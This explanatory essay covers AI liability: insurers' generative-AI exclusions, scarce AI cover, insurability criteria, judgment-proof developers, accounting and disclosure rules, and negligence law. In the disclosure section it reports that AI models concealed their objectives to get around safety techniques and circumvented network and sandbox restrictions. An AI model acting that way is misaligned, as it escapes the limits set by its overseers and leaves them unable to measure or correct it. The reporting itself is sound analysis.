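Most American businesses buy a commercial general liability policy, which pays when the business injures other people or damages their property. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

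- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a firm's products or finished work.

Suppose a heating company's chatbot tells a customer how to relight a boiler, and the boiler explodes. The company's old policy probably did not mention AI, so the insurer might well have had to pay. With the CG 40 47 endorsement attached, the insurer can refuse if the injury arose out of generative AI. According to an article in the National Law Review, "arising out of" is a broad phrase, and the AI need not be the only cause. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and excluded claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a plaintiff's allegation that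 AI was used could be enough to put the cover in doubt.

State regulators have approved most requests for AI exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an approval rate of more than 80 per cent, reported by the news site The Information. It adds that over 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among those that had filed by April, and reports 2,369 exclusion records across 49 states by mid-2026.

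The records in that article are filings with state regulators, although its headline describes them as policies. One insurer may file the same exclusion in dozens of states and never attach it to a policy. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, and later explained that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as limited. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expected no clear picture until policies came up for renewal. By late October 2026, many insurers had obtained the option to exclude AI, but nobody had published a count of the customers who had lost cover.

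Insurers want the option because of "silent" cover, which arises when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. The insurer may then have to pay for a loss it never charged for. In the boiler example, the insurer based the premium on decades of accidents involving human heating engineers. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

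Silent cover may account for most of what insurers would have to pay. The broker Aon estimates that over 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by the *Hindustan Times*. CSIS attributes a similar figure, for AI agents alone, to a study that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC sells AI insurance and gains customers when businesses worry about gaps in their ordinary policies, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

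An insurer could in theory keep covering AI risk and raise the premium. To set that premium, it would need to know which customers use AI, for what, and how carefully, and most insurers have not been asking. A second article in the National Law Review reports the industry's view that, without exclusions, an insurer must either cover AI risk without pricing it into the premium or turn away every business that uses AI. An exclusion lets the insurer keep the customer without covering the AI risk.

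Excluding AI risk protects insurers from a catastrophe they never meant to cover. If an AI system damaged property at 50,000 businesses, the businesses could claim under 50,000 ordinary policies, many of them issued by the same few insurers.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects to the exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on the exclusions. Marsh represents the businesses that buy insurance, so one would expect it to take their side, but its point about disputes is good, because almost any claim could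 have some connection to AI when AI is part of ordinary office software. Studer did accept that AI agents create "genuinely novel exposures", and Verisk is considering further exclusions for them.

### How much cover AI firms can buy

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays up to $50 million if the system performs worse than that. CSIS reports limits of $25 million for the specialist Armilla and $50 million for AIUC. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the insurer Cowbell plans to offer a policy from January 2027 for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents.

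These policies can have large gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude any "black-box" system the customer cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could apply to every frontier model, since developers cannot fully explain what their own models do.

The largest AI cover that journalists have reported is OpenAI's. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* wrote that Aon had arranged up to $300 million of cover for the company against emerging AI risks. This is 0.3 per cent of the $100 billion in the earlier example, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own insurance did not fully cover that settlement.

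George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialise in AI also estimate that these companies face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Both claims help to sell AI insurance. The shortage of cover is easier to believe than the liability estimate, because brokers who sell many other kinds of insurance also report it.

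A small policy, such as $50 million of cover, can still be useful to a large developer that could easily pay that amount itself. Before selling the policy, an insurer often runs simulations to see how frequently the system makes mistakes. The developer can then show investors and regulators that an outsider has examined its technology and risked money on it.

### Berliner's criteria

Insurers have a standard checklist of nine criteria for judging whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, applied it to generative AI.

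| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Insurers struggle to tell chance failures from systematic ones |
| Maximum possible loss | One piece of faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | Single incidents can be very costly, and past claims are few |
| Loss frequency | Data are scarce, and the danger depends on the use |
| Information asymmetry | Customers know more about their systems than insurers do |
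| Adequate premiums | A charge for uncertainty may be too much for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
| Public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The Geneva Association rates the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems for insuring generative AI. It calls its ratings subjective. The ratings cover ordinary business use, such as a chatbot that gives wrong advice, and a catastrophe would score worse on several criteria.

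Other sources count the insurability criteria differently, so these counts are a poor measure of how uninsurable AI is. CSIS repeats the Geneva Association's three failures in one place, but its list of key findings replaces average loss with loss frequency. It also gives the number of other criteria under strain as five in one place and six in another. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes eight criteria to Berliner, not nine, and combines them into six.

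The version by Leung and colleagues has the advantage of listing the independence of losses in a separate row, whereas the Geneva Association discusses correlation only in its text. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that most of the difficulties were familiar to insurers, and that the one clearly new problem was that so many businesses depend on a few underlying models.

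The row on average loss shows how little data insurers have. CSIS lists four cases, three involving false content that AI produced or helped to produce and one involving a copyright claim against a developer. Air Canada owed a passenger 812 Canadian dollars because of its chatbot. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to criminals who imitated its executives on video. A solar company is claiming $110 million from Google over a false AI summary, and Anthropic settled the copyright claim for $1.5 billion. The largest sum is over a million times the smallest, but these are different kinds of event, and an insurer would normally put them in separate classes rather than price them from one average.

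Hidden information is harder to deal with, because raising the premium can drive away the safest customers. Suppose an insurer sells AI firms $50 million of cover each. Careful firms have a 1 per cent chance of a full claim, so their expected loss is $500,000. Careless firms have a 5 per cent chance, so theirs is $2.5 million. The insurer can't tell them apart, and if there are equal numbers of each, it has to charge at least $1.5 million to cover its expected losses. But if careful firms will pay at most $1 million, they leave, and the insurer must charge the remaining careless firms at least $2.5 million. Economists call this adverse selection. It can happen even when the insurer knows the exact probability of a claim for each type of firm, as it does here.

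This appears to be a real problem in AI insurance. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, in which the organisers reported that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI. A model like Anthropic's Mythos is even harder to assess because Anthropic lets only selected organisations use it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers in this position "price uncertainty rather than risk".

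### Which obstacle stops the sale?

Insurers' reasons for declining AI risk seem to depend on the size of the loss. For everyday harms such as the boiler accident, insurers lack claims data and don't know which customers use AI or how well those customers supervise it. Both gaps should shrink as claims accumulate and insurers learn what to ask. Insurers have enough capital for these harms, because any large insurer could pay the claim, and accidents at different heating companies would usually be independent unless the same model gave all of them the same bad advice.

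For these harms, an exclusion may also be a way of charging more. Insurers removed cyberattacks from many ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber insurance, a market that took about twenty years to mature. A business that loses AI cover under its general policy can already buy some of it back from Munich Re, Armilla or AIUC. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no state-approved standard product restored what the new exclusions removed.

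The $300 million limit on OpenAI's cover is harder to explain. According to CSIS, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its property or sea cargo, so the insurance industry has enough capital. The same capital could also back cover for OpenAI, because a lawsuit against the company is unrelated to hurricanes or shipwrecks. This matches the last column of the earlier table, where capital is cheap and the price depends mostly on the odds. Unknown odds and hidden information probably explain much of the shortage at this level. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, which is not far above the cover OpenAI reportedly has.

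Kalinich adds that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. For catastrophes, correlated losses and the shortage of capital explain insurers' refusal much better than unknown odds do. Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers had about $700 billion of capital at the start of 2025, and they need it for earthquakes, storms and everything else they cover. A $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the whole sum. Correlation makes smaller disasters unaffordable too, because an insurer cannot use the same money to cover thousands of customers who may all claim in the same week. Governments have provided backstops for terrorism and nuclear accidents, where private insurers faced similar problems.

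In the filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to insure a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Expertise could improve the estimate of the odds, but this would hardly change the price of covering the largest losses. Even if insurers knew that the yearly chance of a $100 billion claim was exactly 0.1 per cent, an insurer that had to hold the full sum would still need to charge $8.1 billion.

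This conclusion relies partly on public statements by brokers and AI insurers, since insurers have not published the calculations behind their exclusions. Renewals will provide a better test. It would fit the explanation given here if insurers start to offer ordinary businesses AI cover at a higher price as claims data improve, while the limits for frontier developers stay in the hundreds of millions. If those limits rise into the tens of billions once insurers can inspect the developers' models, hidden information was a bigger obstacle than one would infer from the arithmetic.

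## Can a firm account for a catastrophe it cannot price?

Because insurers cover so little of a frontier developer's catastrophic risk, the developer must decide for itself how much to spend on prevention. Weighing the cost of precautions against the expected harm requires a well-founded probability of catastrophe, which nobody has. The firm would also never pay most of the damage.

### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

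In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that firms unable to pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to take care or to buy liability insurance. Such firms are judgment-proof, since victims who win in court can collect no more than the firm has.

Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $5 billion a year. The firm can lose only its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. Suppose also that precautions costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe.

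| Yearly chance without the precautions | Yearly saving to the firm | Yearly saving to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $25 million | $250 million |
| 0.1% | $250 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

The precautions are worth their cost to society once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.04 per cent, but they are worth it to the firm only above 0.4 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, society should therefore want the precautions, while a firm that considers only its own money should refuse them, even if everyone agrees on the odds.

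Unknown odds make this worse. If the evidence only narrows the probability to between 0.01 and 1 per cent, a manager who would rather not spend the money can sincerely believe the top row. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. He also mentions the winner's curse, which affects insurers and could affect developers too. If several firms assess the same danger, the first to release a model is probably one that underestimated it. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which would benefit from the insurance mandate he recommends, though AIUC did not fund the research.

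Some precautions reduce the damage from a catastrophe rather than its probability, and a judgment-proof firm may have no financial reason to take them. If better emergency controls cut the harm in the example from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, society would save $4 billion a year in expectation, but the firm would save nothing because it would lose its $500 billion either way.

Real developers are rich, but not on this scale. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Its stock market launch in November and a private share sale raised over $107 billion more, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The total is about $240 billion, not counting what Anthropic has earned or spent since June.

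Victims would also have to share the money with other creditors. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Sellers notes that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a fixed limit. These promises are still worth no more than the assets available to pay them.

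### Why the accounts show nothing

A firm records a likely future payment in its accounts as a provision, which reduces this year's profit before the firm pays anything. American companies follow a standard called ASC 450, and companies in many other countries follow IAS 37.

| | ASC 450 | IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Book a provision | The firm has probably already incurred a loss and can reasonably estimate it | A past event has created an obligation, payment is more likely than not, and the firm can reliably estimate it |
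| Only describe it in the notes | A loss is reasonably possible, or probable but impossible to estimate | Payment is possible, or probable but impossible to estimate |
| Usually do neither | The chance is remote | The chance is remote |

These rules suit a loss like Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The copying had already happened, authors had sued, and the agreement fixed the amount.

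A firm's accounts leave out a future catastrophe whether or not anyone knows its probability. Accountants would call a known chance of 0.1 per cent remote, but they would leave out a much likelier catastrophe too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Even if an auditor accepted that figure, the firm would record no liability, because the event that would create the obligation has not happened.

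American insurers met the same obstacle in 1975, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board stopped them from booking reserves for future hurricanes and earthquakes. The insurers had long records of storms and could estimate an average yearly loss, but the Board objected that a future storm has not yet cost the insurer anything.

Uncertainty about the size of a loss starts to matter after an accident. Suppose an AI agent damages the computer systems of thousands of hospitals in December, and the developer expects to pay between $2 billion and $40 billion, with every amount in that range equally likely. Under the American standard, ASC 450, it books the minimum, $2 billion, and discloses in the notes that it may lose more. Under the international standard, IAS 37, it would normally book the midpoint, $21 billion. If it can't estimate the loss at all, it books nothing under either standard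 and says so in the notes. An American developer that knows less about its losses may therefore report a higher profit than one that knows more.

A provision wouldn't guarantee money for the victims anyway, since it doesn't require the firm to set aside any cash. Banks and insurers hold capital against rare large losses because separate regulations require it.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

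US law requires public companies to list the main risks to their business, but not to say how likely those risks are. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event matters to investors depends on both its probability and its size. A company may therefore have to disclose the risk of even an unlikely disaster if the disaster would be large enough.

Anthropic published its S-1 filing on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in rival SpaceX's filing, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It describes deciding whether a model is safe enough to release as a judgement call, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, and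 does not guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict.

Nolan points to a more unusual admission by Anthropic that it may come to know less about its models as they improve. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company accepts that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

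In the passages that journalists have quoted, Anthropic gives no probability for any of these dangers, although some of its staff give theirs in public. The State of AI, a commentary site, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10 per cent. An investor who reads only that AI "could" cause a catastrophe can't tell whether the firm means a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

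The length of the warnings is little help in judging the danger. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They have a legal reason to do so, because investors who were warned of a danger will find it harder to sue if it comes true. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down existential risk, mentioning it only briefly to sound like a normal company.

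Outsiders can check what a firm reports about the past. According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic discloses that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". If Anthropic had described such behaviour as only possible, investors might have had a claim, because American courts have let investors sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred.

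OpenAI's equivalent warnings are still private. The company filed a draft confidentially in May 2026 and has since ruled out a listing before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

### Thresholds, verbal ratings and "cannot rule out"

Developers rely mainly on capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the developer promises certain safeguards for any model that has it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

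To apply these definitions, OpenAI has to test what the model can do, which is easier than estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the tests. But tests can miss abilities that a more skilful user would bring out, so even the model's abilities may remain uncertain.

OpenAI has dealt with that doubt by assuming the worse case. In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August it said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra*.

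This formula suits Knightian uncertainty well because it requires the firm to add safeguards when its evidence is inconclusive, without first estimating a probability. It gives less guidance on how strong the safeguards should be. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after classifying it as Critical, and the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. Outsiders can test whether it refuses, but whether the refusals make the release safe enough depends on how often somebody will get around them and how much damage would follow. Judging that still requires the missing probability.

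Anthropic often expresses its conclusion at that step in words. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low but not negligible". One reader may take this to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. For the $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example, the expected loss would be $5 billion at the first probability and $5 million at the second.

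An outsider can still examine the reasoning behind a verbal rating. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a testing organisation, questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is useful evidence that the rating was not just the firm's optimism, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because METR and Anthropic could agree on "low" while having different numbers in mind.

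Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also depend on judgement. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Other experts could repeat the tests, get the same results, and disagree about whether such help is enough to cross the threshold.

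### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

A promise to pause should be easier to check, because people can eventually find out whether a firm stopped. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic would have to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that employees told one critic the policy "binds them to a mast". But the newsletter also points out that the pause was only implicit, and that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

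In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the numerical thresholds in its safety policy with more qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The change made the policy harder for outsiders to enforce, because people can more easily disagree about a description than about a test score. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step away from the original policy. This is weak evidence of a motive, because AI companies' valuations were rising throughout the period.

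Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old policy, an outsider could ask whether the promised safeguards existed and whether the company was still training more capable models. To check the new condition, an outsider must also know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends partly on models its rivals have not released.

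### Competition and short horizons

A serious argument supports the change. A developer that pauses alone loses customers, and the world may be no safer if a less careful rival releases a similar model a month later. Anthropic takes much the same position in its S-1. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its own models to build the next ones.

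The cost of waiting is also much easier to measure than the danger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If delaying a model by a month cost a tenth of that, the company would lose about $1.7 billion, more than three times the yearly expected loss of the judgment-proof firm in the example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Trout adds that safety research has high upfront costs and that rivals can use many of the results for free, so each firm has a reason to do too little of it.

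Managers may have even shorter time horizons than their firms. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, an executive who stays for four years will almost certainly leave before one happens. Spending less on precautions raises profits in each of those years, so a bonus based on profits will reward the executive for taking the risk.

Anthropic's founders are partly protected from this pressure. Together they control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so investors can't remove them for missing a profit target, but also can't remove them for recklessness. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that ordinary shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing.

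Personal liability could make executives more careful. Insurance protects directors and officers from personal claims, but David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse cover because someone had reported a safety problem internally, according to Hindustan Times. Executives would then have a reason to fix the problem, but they might also discourage staff from writing such reports.

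### Do reputation and investors already discipline developers?

A catastrophe would cost a developer's owners more than the damages. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Shareholders would lose that sum, but victims couldn't collect it, because it reflects future profits that a catastrophe would probably destroy. At a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, the shareholders' expected loss would be $1.3 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for the firm in the example and $5 billion for society. This narrows the gap between the owners' loss and society's, but the $1 billion precautions would still save shareholders only $650 million a year.

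Developers also sometimes accept large costs for their principles. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) treats the dispute as an example of what safety limits can cost. He is more doubtful that Anthropic's example made its rivals safer, since regulatory pressure could also explain why their safety frameworks look alike.

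Customers give developers a strong reason to prevent ordinary failures. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects rogue AI agents to hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust. A bank whose AI agent leaks its files can change supplier. Trout argues that this market discipline works much less well when the victims are strangers. People killed in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help may never have been the developer's customers.

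Reputation is also partly shared. KSAT reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry and provoke sweeping regulation. This gives developers a reason to want their rivals to be careful. But a careless developer bears only part of the reputational harm it causes, and some of the rest may fall on developers who were careful.

Investors did not seem put off by Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings. The company sold its shares at $83, above the range it had first proposed, and they opened at $111.50. This doesn't show that investors thought a catastrophe impossible. A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent of losing everything lowers the expected return by about 0.1 percentage points a year, whereas Anthropic's shares fell by about 15 per cent from their first-day high to the close. Nobody could detect such a small discount in such a volatile price.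 There may be no discount at all for human extinction. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, and the same is true of every other investment.

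## Can a court find a firm careless when nobody knows the odds?

A developer that skips a precaution because it could never pay for the harm may still be breaking the law. In the United States, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that no American law shields software from negligence claims. The families of people killed in an AI catastrophe could therefore sue the developer for negligence, even if the victims had never used its products. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the best-known test of reasonable care includes the probability of harm.

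### The Hand formula

In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier in New York harbour, and the row soon broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody knew she was leaking, and she sank with her cargo of flour.

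The appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), he wrote that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the loss *L* if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand did not put numbers into his formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant must be free to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that somebody should have been aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He could judge the danger roughly without measuring it because harbour courts had seen many barges come loose, but no court has comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

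Suppose, as in the insurance example, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and that its yearly chance lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent. Suppose also that each precaution in the table would eliminate the danger for a year.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth its cost if *P* is above | Is it negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.005% | Yes, anywhere in the range |
| $200 million | 0.2% | The range gives no answer |
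| $2 billion | 2% | No, anywhere in the range |

Bounded uncertainty therefore weakens the duty to take costly precautions but not the duty to take cheap ones. The families have to prove their case, so a developer that skipped the $200 million precaution would benefit from the doubt. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help the families much, because there are two plausible middles. One is about 0.5 per cent, halfway between the ends, and at that figure skipping the precaution is negligent. The other is 0.1 per cent, which is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top, and at that figure skipping it is reasonable.

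Real precautions rarely remove a danger completely. If the $5 million precaution removed only a tenth of it, the precaution would be worth its cost only if the chance of the loss were above 0.05 per cent, and the range includes chances both above and below that. The size of the loss matters just as much. On the assumption used earlier, a month's delay might cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion. Even if the delay removed the danger completely, the formula would require it at no chance in the range for a $100 billion loss, but at any chance above 0.034 per cent for a $5 trillion loss.

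Jurors don't usually do this arithmetic, and California's standard instruction to them doesn't mention probabilities. Courts also have several older ways to judge care without a number.

### Foreseeable harm and small chances

A court asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, and usually doesn't require them to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the vapour exploded and burned him. The House of Lords accepted that nobody would have expected an explosion, but held the workmen's employer liable because a lamp could obviously burn a child.

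*Bolton v Stone* (1951) shows how courts treat harm that is foreseeable but unlikely. A cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club could reasonably ignore so small a risk. Lord Reid said that a court should also consider how serious the injury is likely to be, so the same record would not excuse an activity whose accidents could each kill a thousand people.

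The club's thirty-year record was a statistical probability of Knight's second kind. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the judges had no such record. A ship's crew let furnace oil leak into Sydney harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. Such oil is very hard to ignite on water, but the Privy Council found that a competent engineer would have known it was possible. It held the ship's operator liable because a reasonable person ignores a small risk of serious damage only for a good reason, such as the expense of preventing it. The operator had no such reason, because closing a valve would have cost nothing and saved the oil.

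This is close to the first row of the table, and the judges reached their decision without estimating *P*. On the same reasoning, a court could hold a developer liable for a catastrophe that a cheap precaution would have prevented, such as checking that a test environment has no connection to the internet. Foreseeability would seldom be an obstacle, because OpenAI's safety framework and Anthropic's warnings to investors already describe catastrophic harms. A developer that tests its models for a danger will struggle to persuade a court that it couldn't have foreseen that danger.

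A harm that nobody had thought of would be different, because it would involve ignorance rather than Knightian uncertainty. Even then, *Hughes* suggests that the families would need to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer that expected its model might attack computer networks could hardly avoid liability just because the model attacked them in a new way.

Foreseeability also depends on the evidence the parties bring. In the wharf owner's earlier case about the same Sydney fire, the Privy Council decided that nobody could have foreseen it. The wharf owner had little reason to argue otherwise, since its own welders had started the fire. An AI developer controls much of the evidence about its models, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, worries that liability gives developers a reason not to look for more evidence.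 Tests that reveal a danger may help a firm show that it was careful, but victims can also use them to show that it knew of the danger. This matters more for AI than for most products, because society depends on developers to find out what the dangers are.

Jurors would also have to judge the odds after the catastrophe, when it would seem more likely than it did before. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precaution against a flood. About a quarter of those who had to decide beforehand wanted to pay for the precaution, but more than half of those who knew about the flood thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Statistics might correct such a mistake, but there would be none for an AI catastrophe. Not knowing the probability can therefore hurt the developer in court as well as help it.

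### What other developers do

A court can also compare a firm with its rivals. If four developers hire outsiders to test whether their models can help make a pathogen and a fifth doesn't, the fifth has to explain why. The comparison shows that the precaution is available and affordable, but it doesn't show how much danger the precaution prevents. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warns that developers who don't follow the industry's leading safety practices may increase their exposure to liability.

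The reverse argument, that a firm was careful because it did what everybody else did, is weaker. Hand cited an 1843 case in which a schooner broke loose in a gale and hit another ship. The schooner's owners were liable for leaving nobody aboard, even though that was the custom of the harbour. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugs at fault for lacking working radios, although few owners supplied them, because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

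The few leading developers of frontier AI all face the same pressure to release models quickly, so their customs may well be too lax. A court might struggle even to establish what those customs are because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes, developers' practices are often highly opaque. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could punish a developer that caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable firm used. The court would not have to estimate the odds, but this rule would not punish a developer for leaving out a precaution that every other developer had also left out.

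### Was it careless to release the model at all?

For some dangers, the only available precaution may be to hold the model back. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law fails in these cases. In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan discusses, he writes that some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". If no reasonable precaution would have stopped the harm, he argues, a court can't say that the developer should have taken one. On his view, courts in negligence cases judge how carefully a firm carried out an activity, not whether it should have started.

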